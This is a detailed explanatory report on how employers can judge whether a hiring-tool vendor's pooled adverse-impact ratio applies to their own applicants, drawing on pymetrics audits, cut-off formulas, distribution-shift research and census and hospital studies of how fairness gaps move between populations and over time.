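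In one study, researchers at pymetrics analysed 60 models built for 26 employers in 2019 and 2020. The models had screened about 400,000 applicants. The average ratio was 0.93 for Black applicants against White applicants, 0.97 for Hispanic against White applicants, and 0.98 for women against men. The researchers calculated a ratio for each model before averaging, so where people applied did not distort the figures. But they did not publish the individual ratios, so a client could not look up its own.

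They did report the standard deviation of the ratios, which was 0.10 for Black applicants. If the ratios followed a bell curve around 0.93, about a tenth of them would be below 0.8. That is close to the later study's 10.6%, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because some of the spread would be due to chance and the later study used a stricter test. Still, a client that noticed the standard deviation had a reason to ask for its own result.

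In the other study, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues audited pymetrics' code in summer 2020 to examine how the company tested its models before releasing them. Pymetrics ran each model on a reference group, typically of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each protected group. It released the model only if every ratio was at least 0.8, both when the top half of scores passed and when the top 30% passed. The auditors tried and failed to get a biased model through by manipulating the training data, and they concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. Pymetrics funded the work through a grant to the auditors' university, and four of its employees co-authored the paper, but the auditors kept control of the methods and results.

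This audit is good evidence that pymetrics ran its own test properly, but it could not show what would happen with real applicants. Wilson and colleagues warned that the reference group might not represent them. A model that passes with a balanced group of past players can fail with the people who apply to a particular bank or warehouse. The company said it handled this by re-testing models on real applicants after release and replacing any that failed, which the auditors considered a reasonable safeguard. The audit did not cover those re-tests. The 82 positions suggest that the re-tests missed some models or that replacements came too late for many applicants.

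Harver, which now owns pymetrics, does not appear to have published a reply to the 2026 study. A Harver audit summary on the website of the bank Standard Chartered gives a ratio of 0.91 for 58,958 Asian applicants, and the large numbers suggest that it also merges several employers. Asian applicants had the same ratio in Bommasani and colleagues' merged data, even though 47 positions in that data had adverse impact on them. Standard Chartered therefore could not conclude from such a ratio that all its own positions are acceptable.

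### How far the pymetrics results apply

The most serious weakness in the position-level data is that about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, because they missed affected applicants who did not state their race and could not test positions with too little data. Their reasoning is convincing for the number of affected positions but less so for the percentage, since the untested positions could have had better or worse results than the tested ones.

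The data come from one vendor, and a tool that scores games may behave differently from one that reads CVs. They end in 2022, so the models could have changed since. Many of the applicants were outside the United States. Only 16% gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule provided a consistent measure for all the applicants, but a ratio below 0.8 at a British employer is not a finding under American law.

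The study also has no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so the researchers could not tell whether job-related differences between applicants explain some of the low ratios. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* describes a way to adjust for such differences, but the method needs outcome data, which the pymetrics records lack. For the same reason, the researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory procedure would have served these employers equally well. The company's researchers had argued that the fair comparison is with conventional employment tests, many of which have larger racial gaps. An employer choosing between two tools should take that argument seriously, but it still needs results for its own applicants to know its ratio.

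An employer should not treat 10.6% as the chance that its own tool has a problem, because the figure could be much higher or lower at another vendor. But even if the exact count is wrong, a merged ratio of 0.90 can occur with dozens of positions well below 0.8.

### The breakdown to request

The employer should ask first for results from its own positions, then from other employers that use the same model, and then from similar jobs elsewhere. Here, a position means one job screened by one model at one cut-off. If the employer changed the cut-off halfway through the year, it needs two sets of figures.

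| What to request for each position | What the employer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The number of applicants and recommendations in each group | Calculate selection rates and ratios, and combine positions later |
| The number of people of unknown group, and how many the tool recommended | Work out how far the ratio could move |
| The model version, cut-off and dates | Check that the figures describe the tool it will use |
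| The type of job, country and approximate size of each other employer | Find the employers most like itself |
| Any positions or groups the vendor left out, with reasons | See whether the breakdown omits the hardest cases |
| The results of the vendor's own re-tests, and any changes it made | Learn whether the model has failed before |

Counts are more useful than ratios because they show how many people each result is based on. Many position-level results will be based on too few people to interpret alone, and an analyst can combine counts but not bare ratios.

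A vendor can provide the breakdown only if it has demographic data on the applicants. Pymetrics let each employer decide whether applicants would be asked about their race and sex. An employer that has turned such questions off should turn them on or match the tool's recommendations to demographic records it already holds.

Publishing results model by model is feasible. *Gender equity in hiring*, a study of a personality-based algorithm, reports impact ratios by sex for 208 models. The average ratio was about 0.9, but the ratio was below 0.8 for women in eight models and for men in three. The lowest ratios were 0.74 for women and 0.71 for men. If the results were merged, low ratios for women would partly offset low ratios for men.

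### When the vendor cites confidentiality

Many vendors will be reluctant to provide this breakdown. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, based on a review of 18 vendors, found that the industry rarely discloses details about its methods. But the employer doesn't need those details. It could learn almost nothing about how a model works from the number of people recommended, and it has already seen the recommendations for its own applicants.

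The vendor has a better case for protecting its other customers and their applicants. It can replace employers' names with codes and give a broad industry instead of an exact job title. It can also combine several months of data when a group is so small that someone might recognise an individual. These steps lose some detail but still show how much the ratio varies, which is what the employer most needs to know.

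If the vendor still won't release counts for other employers, the employer can ask for a summary of the position-level ratios. For each group, the summary should give the number of positions tested, the number with a ratio below 0.8, the lowest and highest ratios, and the range containing the middle half of the ratios. It should also give the number of positions too small to test. A vendor could fit this on one page without identifying anyone.

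An independent analyst could instead see the full records under a confidentiality agreement and report only the results. The pymetrics studies show that this can work. For the position-level study, the company supplied anonymised applicant identifiers, scores, job codes and demographic data. The researchers had to encrypt the data and delete it when the agreement ended. The company could review a draft for 30 days and ask them to remove confidential information, but could not veto the findings. For the code audit, confidentiality terms covered only source code, data and internal manuals, and the auditors worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics provided. Most employers could not afford a project of that size, but several customers of one vendor could share the cost of a smaller one.

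The best time to ask is before signing or renewing a contract, when the vendor has most to lose by refusing. The contract can require counts for each position every six or twelve months, and notice whenever the vendor changes the model. Confidentiality towards other customers doesn't justify withholding results for the employer's own applicants, so the employer should insist on those even if it gives way on the rest. If a vendor won't even summarize how its ratios vary, the employer should give the pooled result little weight and plan to rely mainly on its own records.

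## Comparing the employer's applicants and cut-off with the vendor's

Even with a full breakdown, none of the vendor's positions may closely match the employer's. The employer then has to judge whether the vendor's 0.84 applies by considering each difference between its hiring and the vendor's data. Some differences change the impact ratio, others change only the error rates, and a few change neither. The employer can check most of them before it knows how anyone performs in the job.

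### The cut-off

The cut-off is the easiest difference to check, because the calculation needs only selection rates. Suppose that scores in two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and that one group's average is d standard deviations below the other's. A share s of the higher-scoring group passes the employer's cut-off. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back to z.

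The cut-off lies −Φ⁻¹(s) standard deviations above the higher-scoring group's average. It is d further above the other group's average, so the share of that group who pass is Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − d). Dividing by s gives the ratio:

impact ratio = Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − d) ÷ s

Take a gap of 0.3 and a cut-off that 20% of the higher-scoring group passes. That cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above the group's average and 1.14 above the other group's. Only 12.7% of the lower-scoring group pass, and 12.7 ÷ 20 is 0.63. In a spreadsheet, the formula is `=NORM.S.DIST(NORM.S.INV(0.2)-0.3,TRUE)/0.2`. The same gap gives very different ratios at other cut-offs:

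| Higher-scoring group selected | Lower-scoring group selected | Gap in percentage points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.7% | 6.3 | 0.93 |
| 60% | 48.1% | 11.9 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 12.7% | 7.3 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 | 0.52 |

The ratio of selection rates falls steadily as the cut-off rises, but the difference in percentage points is widest near the middle and then shrinks. A vendor that reports only the difference could make a strict cut-off look better than a lenient one.

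Industrial psychologists have known this relationship for decades. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, tabulate it for gaps of up to 1.5 standard deviations between the groups' mean scores. If the gap is more than half a standard deviation, the ratio of the groups' pass rates will usually fail the four-fifths rule unless about 90% of the higher-scoring group pass.

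An employer can also calculate the gap in scores from a vendor's selection rates, using d = Φ⁻¹(higher rate) − Φ⁻¹(lower rate). For this vendor, d is 0.20, so the ratio of selection rates would drop below 0.80 if fewer than about 37% of White applicants passed.

In the running example, the tool passes 50% of the employer's White applicants, almost the same share as in the vendor's data. At that cut-off, the formula gives a ratio of 0.84, so a stricter cut-off does not explain the employer's ratio of 0.70. The employer's rates imply a gap of 0.39, nearly twice the vendor's. The remaining explanations are that the employer's applicants differ from the vendor's or that the result is due to chance.

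The formula's result depends heavily on the shape of the two curves, particularly at strict cut-offs. If the lower-scoring group's scores were spread 20% more widely, the ratio at the 5% cut-off would be 1.05 instead of 0.52. The gap calculated from a merged result may also partly reflect which employers each group applied to. An employer should therefore ask the vendor for the number of applicants for comparable positions, by group, in each of about ten score bands. It can then count how many in each group would have passed its own cut-off, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

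A strict cut-off also makes the ratio less stable. Sackett and colleagues describe an employer that selects 30 of 300 applicants, 60 of whom belong to a minority group. Even if the two groups have identical score distributions, the ratio will be below 0.80 in 24% of such samples.

### Who applies within each group

Different applicants can change the ratio because a group's selection rate is an average over the kinds of people in it:

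selection rate of a group = sum, over all kinds of applicant, of (share of the group who are of that kind × share of that kind whom the tool selects)

Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants with unbroken employment and 30% of those with a career break, whatever their sex. In the vendor's data, 10% of men and 20% of women have had a break. One employer runs a return-to-work scheme, so 60% of its female applicants have had a break, while the figure for its male applicants is still 10%.

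| Data | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 57% | 54% | 0.95 |
| Employer with the scheme | 57% | 42% | 0.74 |

The tool treats men and women with the same history identically, yet the ratio still falls well below 0.80. An employer that saw only the ratio might conclude that the tool marks women down for being women, or blame the scheme. It would be more useful to ask whether career breaks predict how well someone will do the job. If they don't, the tool is penalising applicants for something irrelevant that is common among this employer's female applicants.

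Covariate shift occurs when the employer's applicants have a different mix of features from the vendor's, but people with the same features are still equally likely to do well in the job. It can change error rates as well as selection rates. The score stays calibrated if it captures everything the features reveal about job performance. Otherwise, the employer's applicants who score 70 may be a different mix of people from the vendor's, with a different chance of success.

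The employer's task is much harder if its applicants include kinds of people whom the vendor's data lacked. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "subpopulation shift", where familiar kinds of people appear in new proportions, from "domain shift", where some kinds are new. Under subpopulation shift, an analyst can reweight the vendor's results. Suppose that among capable applicants with foreign qualifications, a tool rejects women 20 percentage points more often than men, and that among those with domestic qualifications, it rejects both equally often. If 10% of capable applicants of each sex in the vendor's data have foreign qualifications, the overall gap is 2 points. At an employer where 90% do, it is 18 points.

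Reweighting can't help if the vendor's data contained no applications with foreign qualifications. The employer would have to run the tool on such applications to find out how it scores them. If the tool uses a general-purpose language model, a new prompt or job advert can also change the scores.

### A group's share of the pool

With a fixed score cut-off, each group's selection rate depends only on that group's own scores, not on its share of the applicants. Doubling the number of Black applicants without changing their mix of scores does not change the ratio of their selection rate to another group's, or the error rates and calibration within each group.

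When an employer takes the top k applicants, the cut-off depends on who else applies. Suppose the scores have the 0.3 gap and the employer takes the top 20% overall. If the lower-scoring group makes up 10% of the pool, the ratio is 0.64. If it makes up 60%, the cut-off is lower and the ratio rises to 0.66. New York City's scoring rate depends on the pool in the same way.

The number of applicants per place has a larger effect. An employer that always interviews 20 people selects 20% of a pool of 100 but 5% of a pool of 400. With the same 0.3 gap, and a lower-scoring group that makes up 10% of the pool, the ratio falls from 0.64 to 0.52. The employer can therefore fail the four-fifths rule by a wider margin only because more people applied.

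### How many applicants could do the job

The share of applicants who would do the job well can also differ between groups, and each group's share can vary between employers. Suppose an engineering firm's outreach campaign persuades many women to apply, including many without the necessary experience. The tool's data on capable women follow the same pattern as before, as do its data on the others, but the proportion of female applicants who are capable has changed. Researchers call this label shift, or prior probability shift.

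Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse the case where the proportions change differently in each group. The selection rate is then

selection rate = q × t + (1 − q) × f

where q is the share of the group who are capable, t is the share of capable applicants whom the tool selects, and f is the share of the others whom it selects. Under this kind of shift t and f stay fixed, so error-rate gaps carry over exactly. Selection-rate gaps and calibration usually don't.

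Suppose the tool selects 70% of capable applicants and 30% of the others, for both sexes. In the vendor's data, half of each sex is capable, so the tool selects 50% of each and the ratio is 1.00. At the engineering firm, half of the men but only 30% of the women are capable. The tool still selects 50% of the men but only 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 30%, or 42%, of the women, so the ratio is 0.84. Among the people it selects, 70% of the men and 50% of the women are capable.

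Asiaee and Aryan also prove that equal selection rates will rarely stay equal after such a change. They can stay equal if the tool is no better than chance, or if the shares of capable applicants in the two groups change in a particular proportion. In the example, where t and f are the same for both sexes, both shares would have to change by the same number of percentage points. An employer shouldn't expect a vendor's ratio of exactly 1.00 to recur with its own applicants, even if the tool is equally accurate for every group.

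An employer that knows t and f from the vendor and its own selection rate can also solve the equation for q, without waiting to see how anyone performs. The two researchers use more refined versions of this method to estimate selection-rate gaps in a new population. But the method assumes that the tool scores capable people the same way everywhere. If the tool gave capable women at this firm lower scores for some irrelevant reason, the calculation would make it appear that fewer women were capable.

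In the running example, if t and f were again 70% and 30%, selection rates of 50% and 35% would imply that half of the employer's White applicants could do the job but only one in eight of its Black applicants could. The employer should question the assumption before accepting such a figure. Asiaee and Aryan warn against using this sort of explanation to dismiss legitimate concerns about fairness. They built the shifts in their data to satisfy the assumption, so their experiments can't show how often it holds.

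### What the features mean for the job

The job can differ even when the applicants and their features are the same. Suppose a vendor tested its tool on applicants for shop work, where previous shop experience predicts success, and an online retailer uses it to hire people who answer customers by email. If the women in the pool have more shop experience and the men have more experience with written customer support, a tool that favours shop experience may reject capable men more often than capable women.

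The impact ratio would not reveal a difference in how applicants' features relate to job performance. The tool still gives the same scores for the same features, so the selection rates are unchanged and only the error rates and calibration change. An employer without performance data can still compare the main tasks of its job with those of the jobs in the vendor's data.

| What differs from the vendor's data | Selection-rate gap | Error-rate gap | Calibration of scores |
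|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |
| Mix of applicants within a group | Can change | Can change | Can change, unless the score captures all that the features reveal |
| Group's share of the pool, fixed cut-off | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Group's share of the pool, top k selected | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |
| Share of a group who are capable | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |
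| What the features mean for the job | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |

Each row supposes that nothing else differs.

### Conditions for a result to carry over

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out general conditions under which a result measured in one place will hold in another. They build on earlier work that draws the causes of each variable as a graph. In hiring terms, with the tool and cut-off unchanged, the conditions are these:

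| Result | Carries over if |
|---|---|
| Error rate among applicants with the same features | Applicants with the same features are equally likely to do well in both places |
| Selection-rate gap | Each group has the same mix of features in both places |
| Error-rate gap | The capable members of each group have the same mix of features in both places, and so do the other members |

"Features" means everything the tool reads. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since two differences can cancel out. Without outcome data, an employer can check only the condition for selection rates, because that condition concerns only who applied.

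In the first of the paper's two discouraging medical examples, the researchers trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from clinics in two US states. On other American cases, its accuracy differed by at most about 1 percentage point between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was nearly 13 points. None of the three conditions held, because the Colombian patients were older, they had a different mix of diagnoses, and their photographs differed even from those of American patients of similar age and diagnosis.

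The second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. The researchers trained it on patients in a Boston hospital's general units and tested it on those in the same hospital's cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 point to 2.7. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but patients aged 45 to 64 fared relatively badly in the general units and relatively well in the cardiac ones. An employer that compares only the lowest ratio in two reports could miss a similar change, since the lowest ratio might belong to a different group in each.

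The researchers then adjusted the model to remove its error-rate gap between age groups in the general units. The adjustment worked there and also cut the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the accuracy gap to 11.4 points and tripled the error-rate gap. A vendor's assurance that it has corrected its tool for bias therefore applies only to the data it used for the correction.

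These are medical systems, so we can't use the sizes of the gaps to predict gaps in hiring. But several things changed at once, and that probably happens in hiring too. A hospital and a warehouse differ in who applies, how many applicants are capable and what the job requires, and no single row of the earlier table covers all three.

Schrouff and colleagues also offer a statistical test to identify which parts of the data have shifted. It compares each variable between the two places after weighting the data so that the variable's causes match. The test misses differences when samples are small and can't detect changes in unrecorded variables. The researchers recommend using it to find possible problems, not to show that nothing has changed.

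### What newer work adds about error rates

A difference in error rates between groups does not by itself prove that a tool is faulty. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates for different groups if the groups differ in their features or in the share of people who are capable.

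They suggest comparing the groups again after weighting one of them to match the other's features. In the career-break example, an analyst would give more weight to women without a break until breaks were equally common among women and men. If the difference disappears, the mix of applicants explains it. If a difference remains, the same features may mean different things for different groups, perhaps because men and women describe similar achievements differently on their CVs. Even when weighting explains a gap, it doesn't show that the employer should accept it.

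Another problem is that performance data cover only the people employers hired. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) developed a way to estimate a model's error in a new population despite this limit. It needs features for everyone in both populations, but outcomes only for the people hired in the original data. The method weights each hired person by how many times as common people like them are in the new population as in the original one, divided by their chance of having been hired. If a kind of applicant is three times as common at the new employer, and the original employers hired one in four of them, each such hire gets a weight of 3 ÷ 0.25 = 12.

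The method rests on four assumptions:

- Hiring decisions depended only on recorded features, apart from chance.
- People with the same features are equally likely to do well in both populations.
- Every kind of applicant had some chance of being hired.
- The original data include enough of every kind of applicant found in the new population.

The data cannot directly confirm either of the first two assumptions. A recruiter who noticed something promising at interview and didn't write it down would violate the first, and the online retailer would violate the second. A strict automated cut-off violates the third, because nobody below it is ever hired. Ulichney and Coston found that their estimates were closer to the truth than those from methods that handled only one of the two problems, but they tested this on hospital records. A large vendor with good performance data could try their method,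 though most employers could not do so alone.

### How far a gap could grow

The conditions above must hold exactly, but two employers' applicants are never exactly alike, so it is more practical to ask how much worse a gap could get if the applicants differ by a known amount. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derived upper limits on that change in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. They measure the gap as a difference between selection rates, not a ratio.

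For a change in the mix of applicants, the analyst needs the vendor's selection rate for each group and a weight for each kind of applicant. The weight is that kind's share of the group at the employer divided by its share in the vendor's data. For two groups,

new gap ≤ old gap + sum, over both groups, of √(r × (1 − r) × variance of the weights)

where r is the group's selection rate in the vendor's data. The reasoning is short. A group's selection rate changes only to the extent that the tool favours, or disfavours, the kinds of people who have become more common. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the two coincide as closely as the numbers permit.

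In the career-break example, the share of women with a break rose from 20% to 60%. Women with a break have a weight of 3 and the others 0.5, so the variance of women's weights is 1. Men's weights are all 1, so they add nothing to the bound. The bound is the old gap of 3 points plus about 50 points for women, or about 53 points. The actual gap was 15 points.

The allowance grows in proportion to the shift. If the share of women with a break had risen only from 20% to 25%, the allowance would be an eighth as large and the bound would be about 9 points, compared with an actual gap of 4.5. The allowance is largest when the tool selects about half of a group. Strict cut-offs make it smaller, but they aren't safe, because the ratio can still fall a long way.

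For a change in the share of capable applicants, the limit is simpler. With two groups,

new gap ≤ old gap + sum, over both groups, of (change in capable share × difference between t and f)

At the engineering firm, the capable share of women fell by 20 points, and t and f differ by 40 points, so the gap could grow by at most 0.20 × 0.40, or 8 points. It grew by the full 8 points. If the capable share of men had also fallen by 20 points, the bound would have been 16 points even though the actual gap would have stayed at zero, because the bound ignores the direction of the changes. The bound also grows with the tool's accuracy, because a more accurate tool responds more to real differences in who is capable.

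Chen and colleagues tested both limits by comparing women with men in about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018. Their models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they moved a model from one state to another, the main change was in the mix of people, and the limit on the selection-rate gap was useful only for some cut-offs. When they moved a model from 2014 to 2018 in the same state, the main change was in how many people earned that much. The limit for this change was too high but of the right order of magnitude. Neither limit covers both changes, and analysts can't simply add the two together.

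A more recent approach considers every population within a chosen distance of the vendor's data. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, ask how large the gap could become if each applicant's features changed by no more than a small amount. In a simplified version of their result, the worst gap is at most

old gap + (share of all applicants close to the cut-off ÷ smaller group's share of all applicants)

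An applicant is "close" if the small change could move them across the cut-off. Suppose the old gap is 8 points and 3% of applicants are that close. The gap could then reach at most 23 points if the smaller group makes up 20% of applicants, or 68 points if it makes up 5%. A limit of 68 points is too high to be reassuring. The method assumes that the group shares and the share of capable people stay fixed, so it doesn't cover the engineering firm's outreach campaign.

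Ehyaei and colleagues also show that chance alone can change fairness results. They trained a model once and measured its fairness on repeated samples of 1,000 people. On some datasets the results varied widely, although neither the model nor the population had changed.

All these limits are more useful to a vendor than to an employer. A vendor can calculate them for a customer it has not yet served, and a low limit would be reassuring. A high limit is of little use to the employer, since the actual gap may be far smaller. An employer that can run the tool on last year's applications doesn't need a limit, because it can measure the gap by counting the applicants the tool selects.

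### A checklist that needs no outcome data

An employer can fill in the following table from its own applications and the vendor's answers.

| What to compare with the vendor's data | Where to find it | What to do if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most selected group that passes | Both sets of selection rates | Recalculate the ratio with the cut-off formula, or with the vendor's score bands |
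| Fixed score or top k, and applicants per place | Recruitment records and the vendor | Calculate the ratio for the busiest vacancy as well as the average one |
| Experience, qualifications, career breaks and route of application, separately for each group | Application forms | Reweight the vendor's selection rates to the employer's mix |
| Kinds of applicant missing from the vendor's data | The vendor's description of its data | Run the tool on such applications before relying on it |
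| Number of people in each group just above and just below the cut-off | The tool's scores | Treat the ratio as unstable if a few people would change it |
| Outreach, referral schemes and minimum requirements | The recruitment team | Expect selection rates to differ, and look for the cause before blaming either the tool or the applicants |
| Main tasks of the job | Job descriptions | Don't rely on the vendor's error rates or evidence of validity |

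The rows about applicants need figures for each group, because an overall comparison would have missed most of what happened at the employer with the return-to-work scheme, where only the women's histories had changed.

In the running example, the employer has already ruled out the cut-off using the first row. Black applicants make up 21% of the two groups combined at the employer and 33% in the vendor's data, but this difference doesn't matter when the cut-off is fixed. The employer should next look at the histories of its Black and White applicants. With 40 Black applicants, its figures will be rough, but it can improve them by including applications from before it bought the tool, because this comparison depends on who applied, not on whom the tool selected.

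## How far results have moved between populations

An employer can use the checklist to see whether its applicants differ from the vendor's, but not to tell how much a fairness result usually changes when they do. Researchers have rarely been able to test one hiring tool at several employers. They have run similar tests with census surveys and hospital records, training a model on data from one place and measuring the gap between groups in another.

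### One income model in many states

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built models that predict whether a working person earns more than $50,000. Their data came from the American Community Survey, a compulsory survey that the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. They trained each model in one state and tested it, unchanged, in the other 49. Their main measure was the share of White people predicted to be high earners minus the share of Black people, which is equivalent to a selection-rate gap in hiring. For a model trained on the whole country, the gap was 17.7 percentage points.

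When the researchers applied a model to another state, its accuracy and the gap in selection rates between White and Black people could each rise or fall, and they called the results unpredictable. Even after they adjusted the models to select White and Black people at equal rates in the original state, the gap could reappear in other states. The pattern was similar for models that predicted employment, public health insurance and commuting time.

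Some of this variation is sampling noise, which varies by state. The national gap has a margin of error of only 0.2 points, but Ding and colleagues tested their models on a fifth of each state's data. In a sample like the 2019 survey, that fifth would include about 2,350 Black workers in Georgia and four in Montana. If a model selects a quarter of Black workers, the margin of error on that rate is just under 2 points in Georgia, while Montana has too few Black workers in the sample for a meaningful rate.

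Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, used the same survey to compare error rates. They trained a model for each state and for Puerto Rico, then tested each model in all the others. California's model was one of the fairest, but in the median place it was tested, its false negative rates for Black and White people differed by 12.8 percentage points and its false positive rates by 8.1.

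Models trained on the whole country generally had smaller gaps that varied less. Pooling data can therefore be a good way to train a tool, even though it is a poor way to report results. But after the researchers corrected the national model for bias, it still had unusually large gaps between Black and White people in six states. Chance could easily explain the gaps in Montana and South Dakota, which had about 20 and 50 Black respondents. It is a less likely explanation in Missouri, another of the six, which had about 2,200.

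Ghodsi and colleagues also measured how similar the states' populations were, and concluded that models tend to be fairer where the population resembles the training data. Their examples are mixed. The combined error-rate gap was 0.35 for North Carolina, the state most like the others, 0.17 for Idaho, which was in the middle, and 0.30 for Massachusetts, the least similar. An employer may therefore not be able to judge from a single similarity score whether a vendor's result applies to its applicants.

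A small gap can also mean that the model does badly for every group. Puerto Rico had a small gap in false negatives because the model misclassified almost all the high earners there, whatever their race.

### Census results that stayed stable

Two more recent papers, both using models trained in California, found less movement. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) tested models in 11 states whose populations were between 68% and 95% White. The gap of a model trained without any fairness correction was among those that changed least with that percentage. But it was further from the paper's target than the gap of the paper's own method, so a stable result was not necessarily a good one.

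*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) tested models that predict who has public health insurance. The researchers trained the models on 20,000 Californians, tested them on 5,000 people from each of eight states, including California, and repeated this 100 times. With the paper's own fairness method, true positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 4.9% of the 800 tests, about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Overall performance was poor mainly in Florida, Georgia and Texas, whose populations were very unlike those of the other five states. Average performance can therefore change a lot without a detectable change in the gap between groups, although a sample of 5,000 people split between five racial groups could easily miss a moderate gap.

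### Chest X-rays at other hospitals

Medical researchers often test a model at hospitals that did not supply its training data. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured how often the models missed illness in each group of patients.

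In Boston, the rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several correction methods closed that gap with little loss of accuracy.

The researchers then calculated how closely the models' fairness in Boston correlated with their fairness elsewhere, for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. The correlations ranged from 0.98, where fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere almost perfectly, to −0.50, where the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five were negative and another three were weak. Accuracy was much more predictable, and the most accurate models in Boston were usually the most accurate elsewhere too. A vendor that shows its tool is accurate at a new employer therefore hasn't shown that its fairness result holds there.

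On average, choosing models whose internal data revealed the least about a patient's age, sex or race led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. A vendor could try this when it chooses between versions of a tool, but an employer usually has no access to that data.

In one example, Yang and colleagues moved a model from Stanford to Boston. The table compares the change in its fairness gap with two results from Schrouff and colleagues, whose skin and intensive-care models appeared in the previous section.

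| Model | Groups compared | Gap at first site | Gap at second site | Could chance explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Women and men, ill patients wrongly called healthy | −0.1 points | 3.2 points | Probably not |
| Skin conditions | Age groups, accuracy | 1.1 points | 12.9 points | Partly |
| Intensive care | Women and men, accuracy | 1.0 point | 2.7 points | Yes |

The last column is a rough judgement based on sample sizes. The Boston X-ray test set had more than 25,000 images each of women and men, so the margin of error on the gap is about 1 point. The model got worse for both sexes, but the rate at which it called ill patients healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. Some of this could be due to the cut-off, which the researchers chose anew for each dataset.

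The skin data from Colombia included only 128 women over 65, so the margin of error on accuracy for that group is roughly 7 points. The largest gap among several groups also tends to be bigger in small samples, because chance makes the groups' results differ more. Chance could therefore account for several of the 12 extra points, though probably not all.

The first test in the intensive-care study used about 1,760 patients. If the model was right about three-quarters of the time, the margin of error on the gap between women and men was about 4 points. That is more than twice the reported change, so the change is weak evidence that the gap grew.

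A model's performance can also differ between hospitals without differing significantly between demographic groups. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* describes models that predict how lung-cancer patients will respond to treatment. At one centre, one model correctly identified 96% of the patients whose disease was brought under control, but at another it identified only 63%. This rate did not differ significantly between women and men. The paper also reports that, in a separate set of patients, its classification models performed equally across race and sex. A related survival model scored 0.68 for Black patients and 0.63 for White patients on a measure of how well it ranked them, but that difference was not significant. The samples may have been too small to reveal moderate gaps.

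### Changes over time

A gap can also change over time in the same place. However, when Ding and colleagues tested nationwide income models from 2014 on data from each year up to 2018, accuracy fell slightly but the gap between White and Black selection rates stayed almost constant, even in models they had adjusted to remove it. This is the best evidence in the census studies that a fairness result can last for several years.

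However, a stable national figure may hide changes within states. When Chen and colleagues tested single-state models from 2014 on 2018 data, the gap between women's and men's selection rates widened in some cases while accuracy fell.

Retraining on more recent data doesn't necessarily narrow the gaps between groups. Ding and colleagues compared a model trained on data from about 50,000 people in 1994 with one trained on data from 1.6 million people in 2018. The newer model correctly identified a larger share of both White and Black people earning more than $50,000, but the gap between those shares rose from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because $50,000 was a much higher income in 1994.

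The longest record comes from American veterans' hospitals. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then tracked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, over nearly 1.6 million operations. All three became less accurate, but the gaps between groups followed several patterns:

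| Model | Groups | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Black and White patients | Accuracy gap stayed stable, although overall accuracy fell |
| Pneumonia | Black and White patients | Accuracy gap widened, because accuracy fell further for Black patients |
| All three | Women and men | Accuracy gap widened |
| Pneumonia | Women and men | Calibration gap narrowed, because predictions for men got worse |

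The last two rows show that, over the same decade, one pneumonia model could appear less fair by one measure and more fair by another. The calibration gap narrowed, but predictions for women did not improve.

Davis and colleagues also tested the effect of updating the models to keep predictions accurate for patients as a whole. Updating the readmission model brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to near its starting level. Updating the pneumonia model improved calibration more for men than for women, so in later years the calibration gap was larger than it would have been without the update. A vendor that updates its tool to improve average performance should therefore remeasure the gaps between groups.

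Even this study had too few people for some comparisons. The first test set contained about 34,000 operations, but few were on women who then developed pneumonia. The model's sensitivity, the share of actual pneumonia cases it flagged, was 17.9 points lower for women than for men (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 34.4 points). The researchers describe the work as exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a 1% significance threshold to reduce chance findings.

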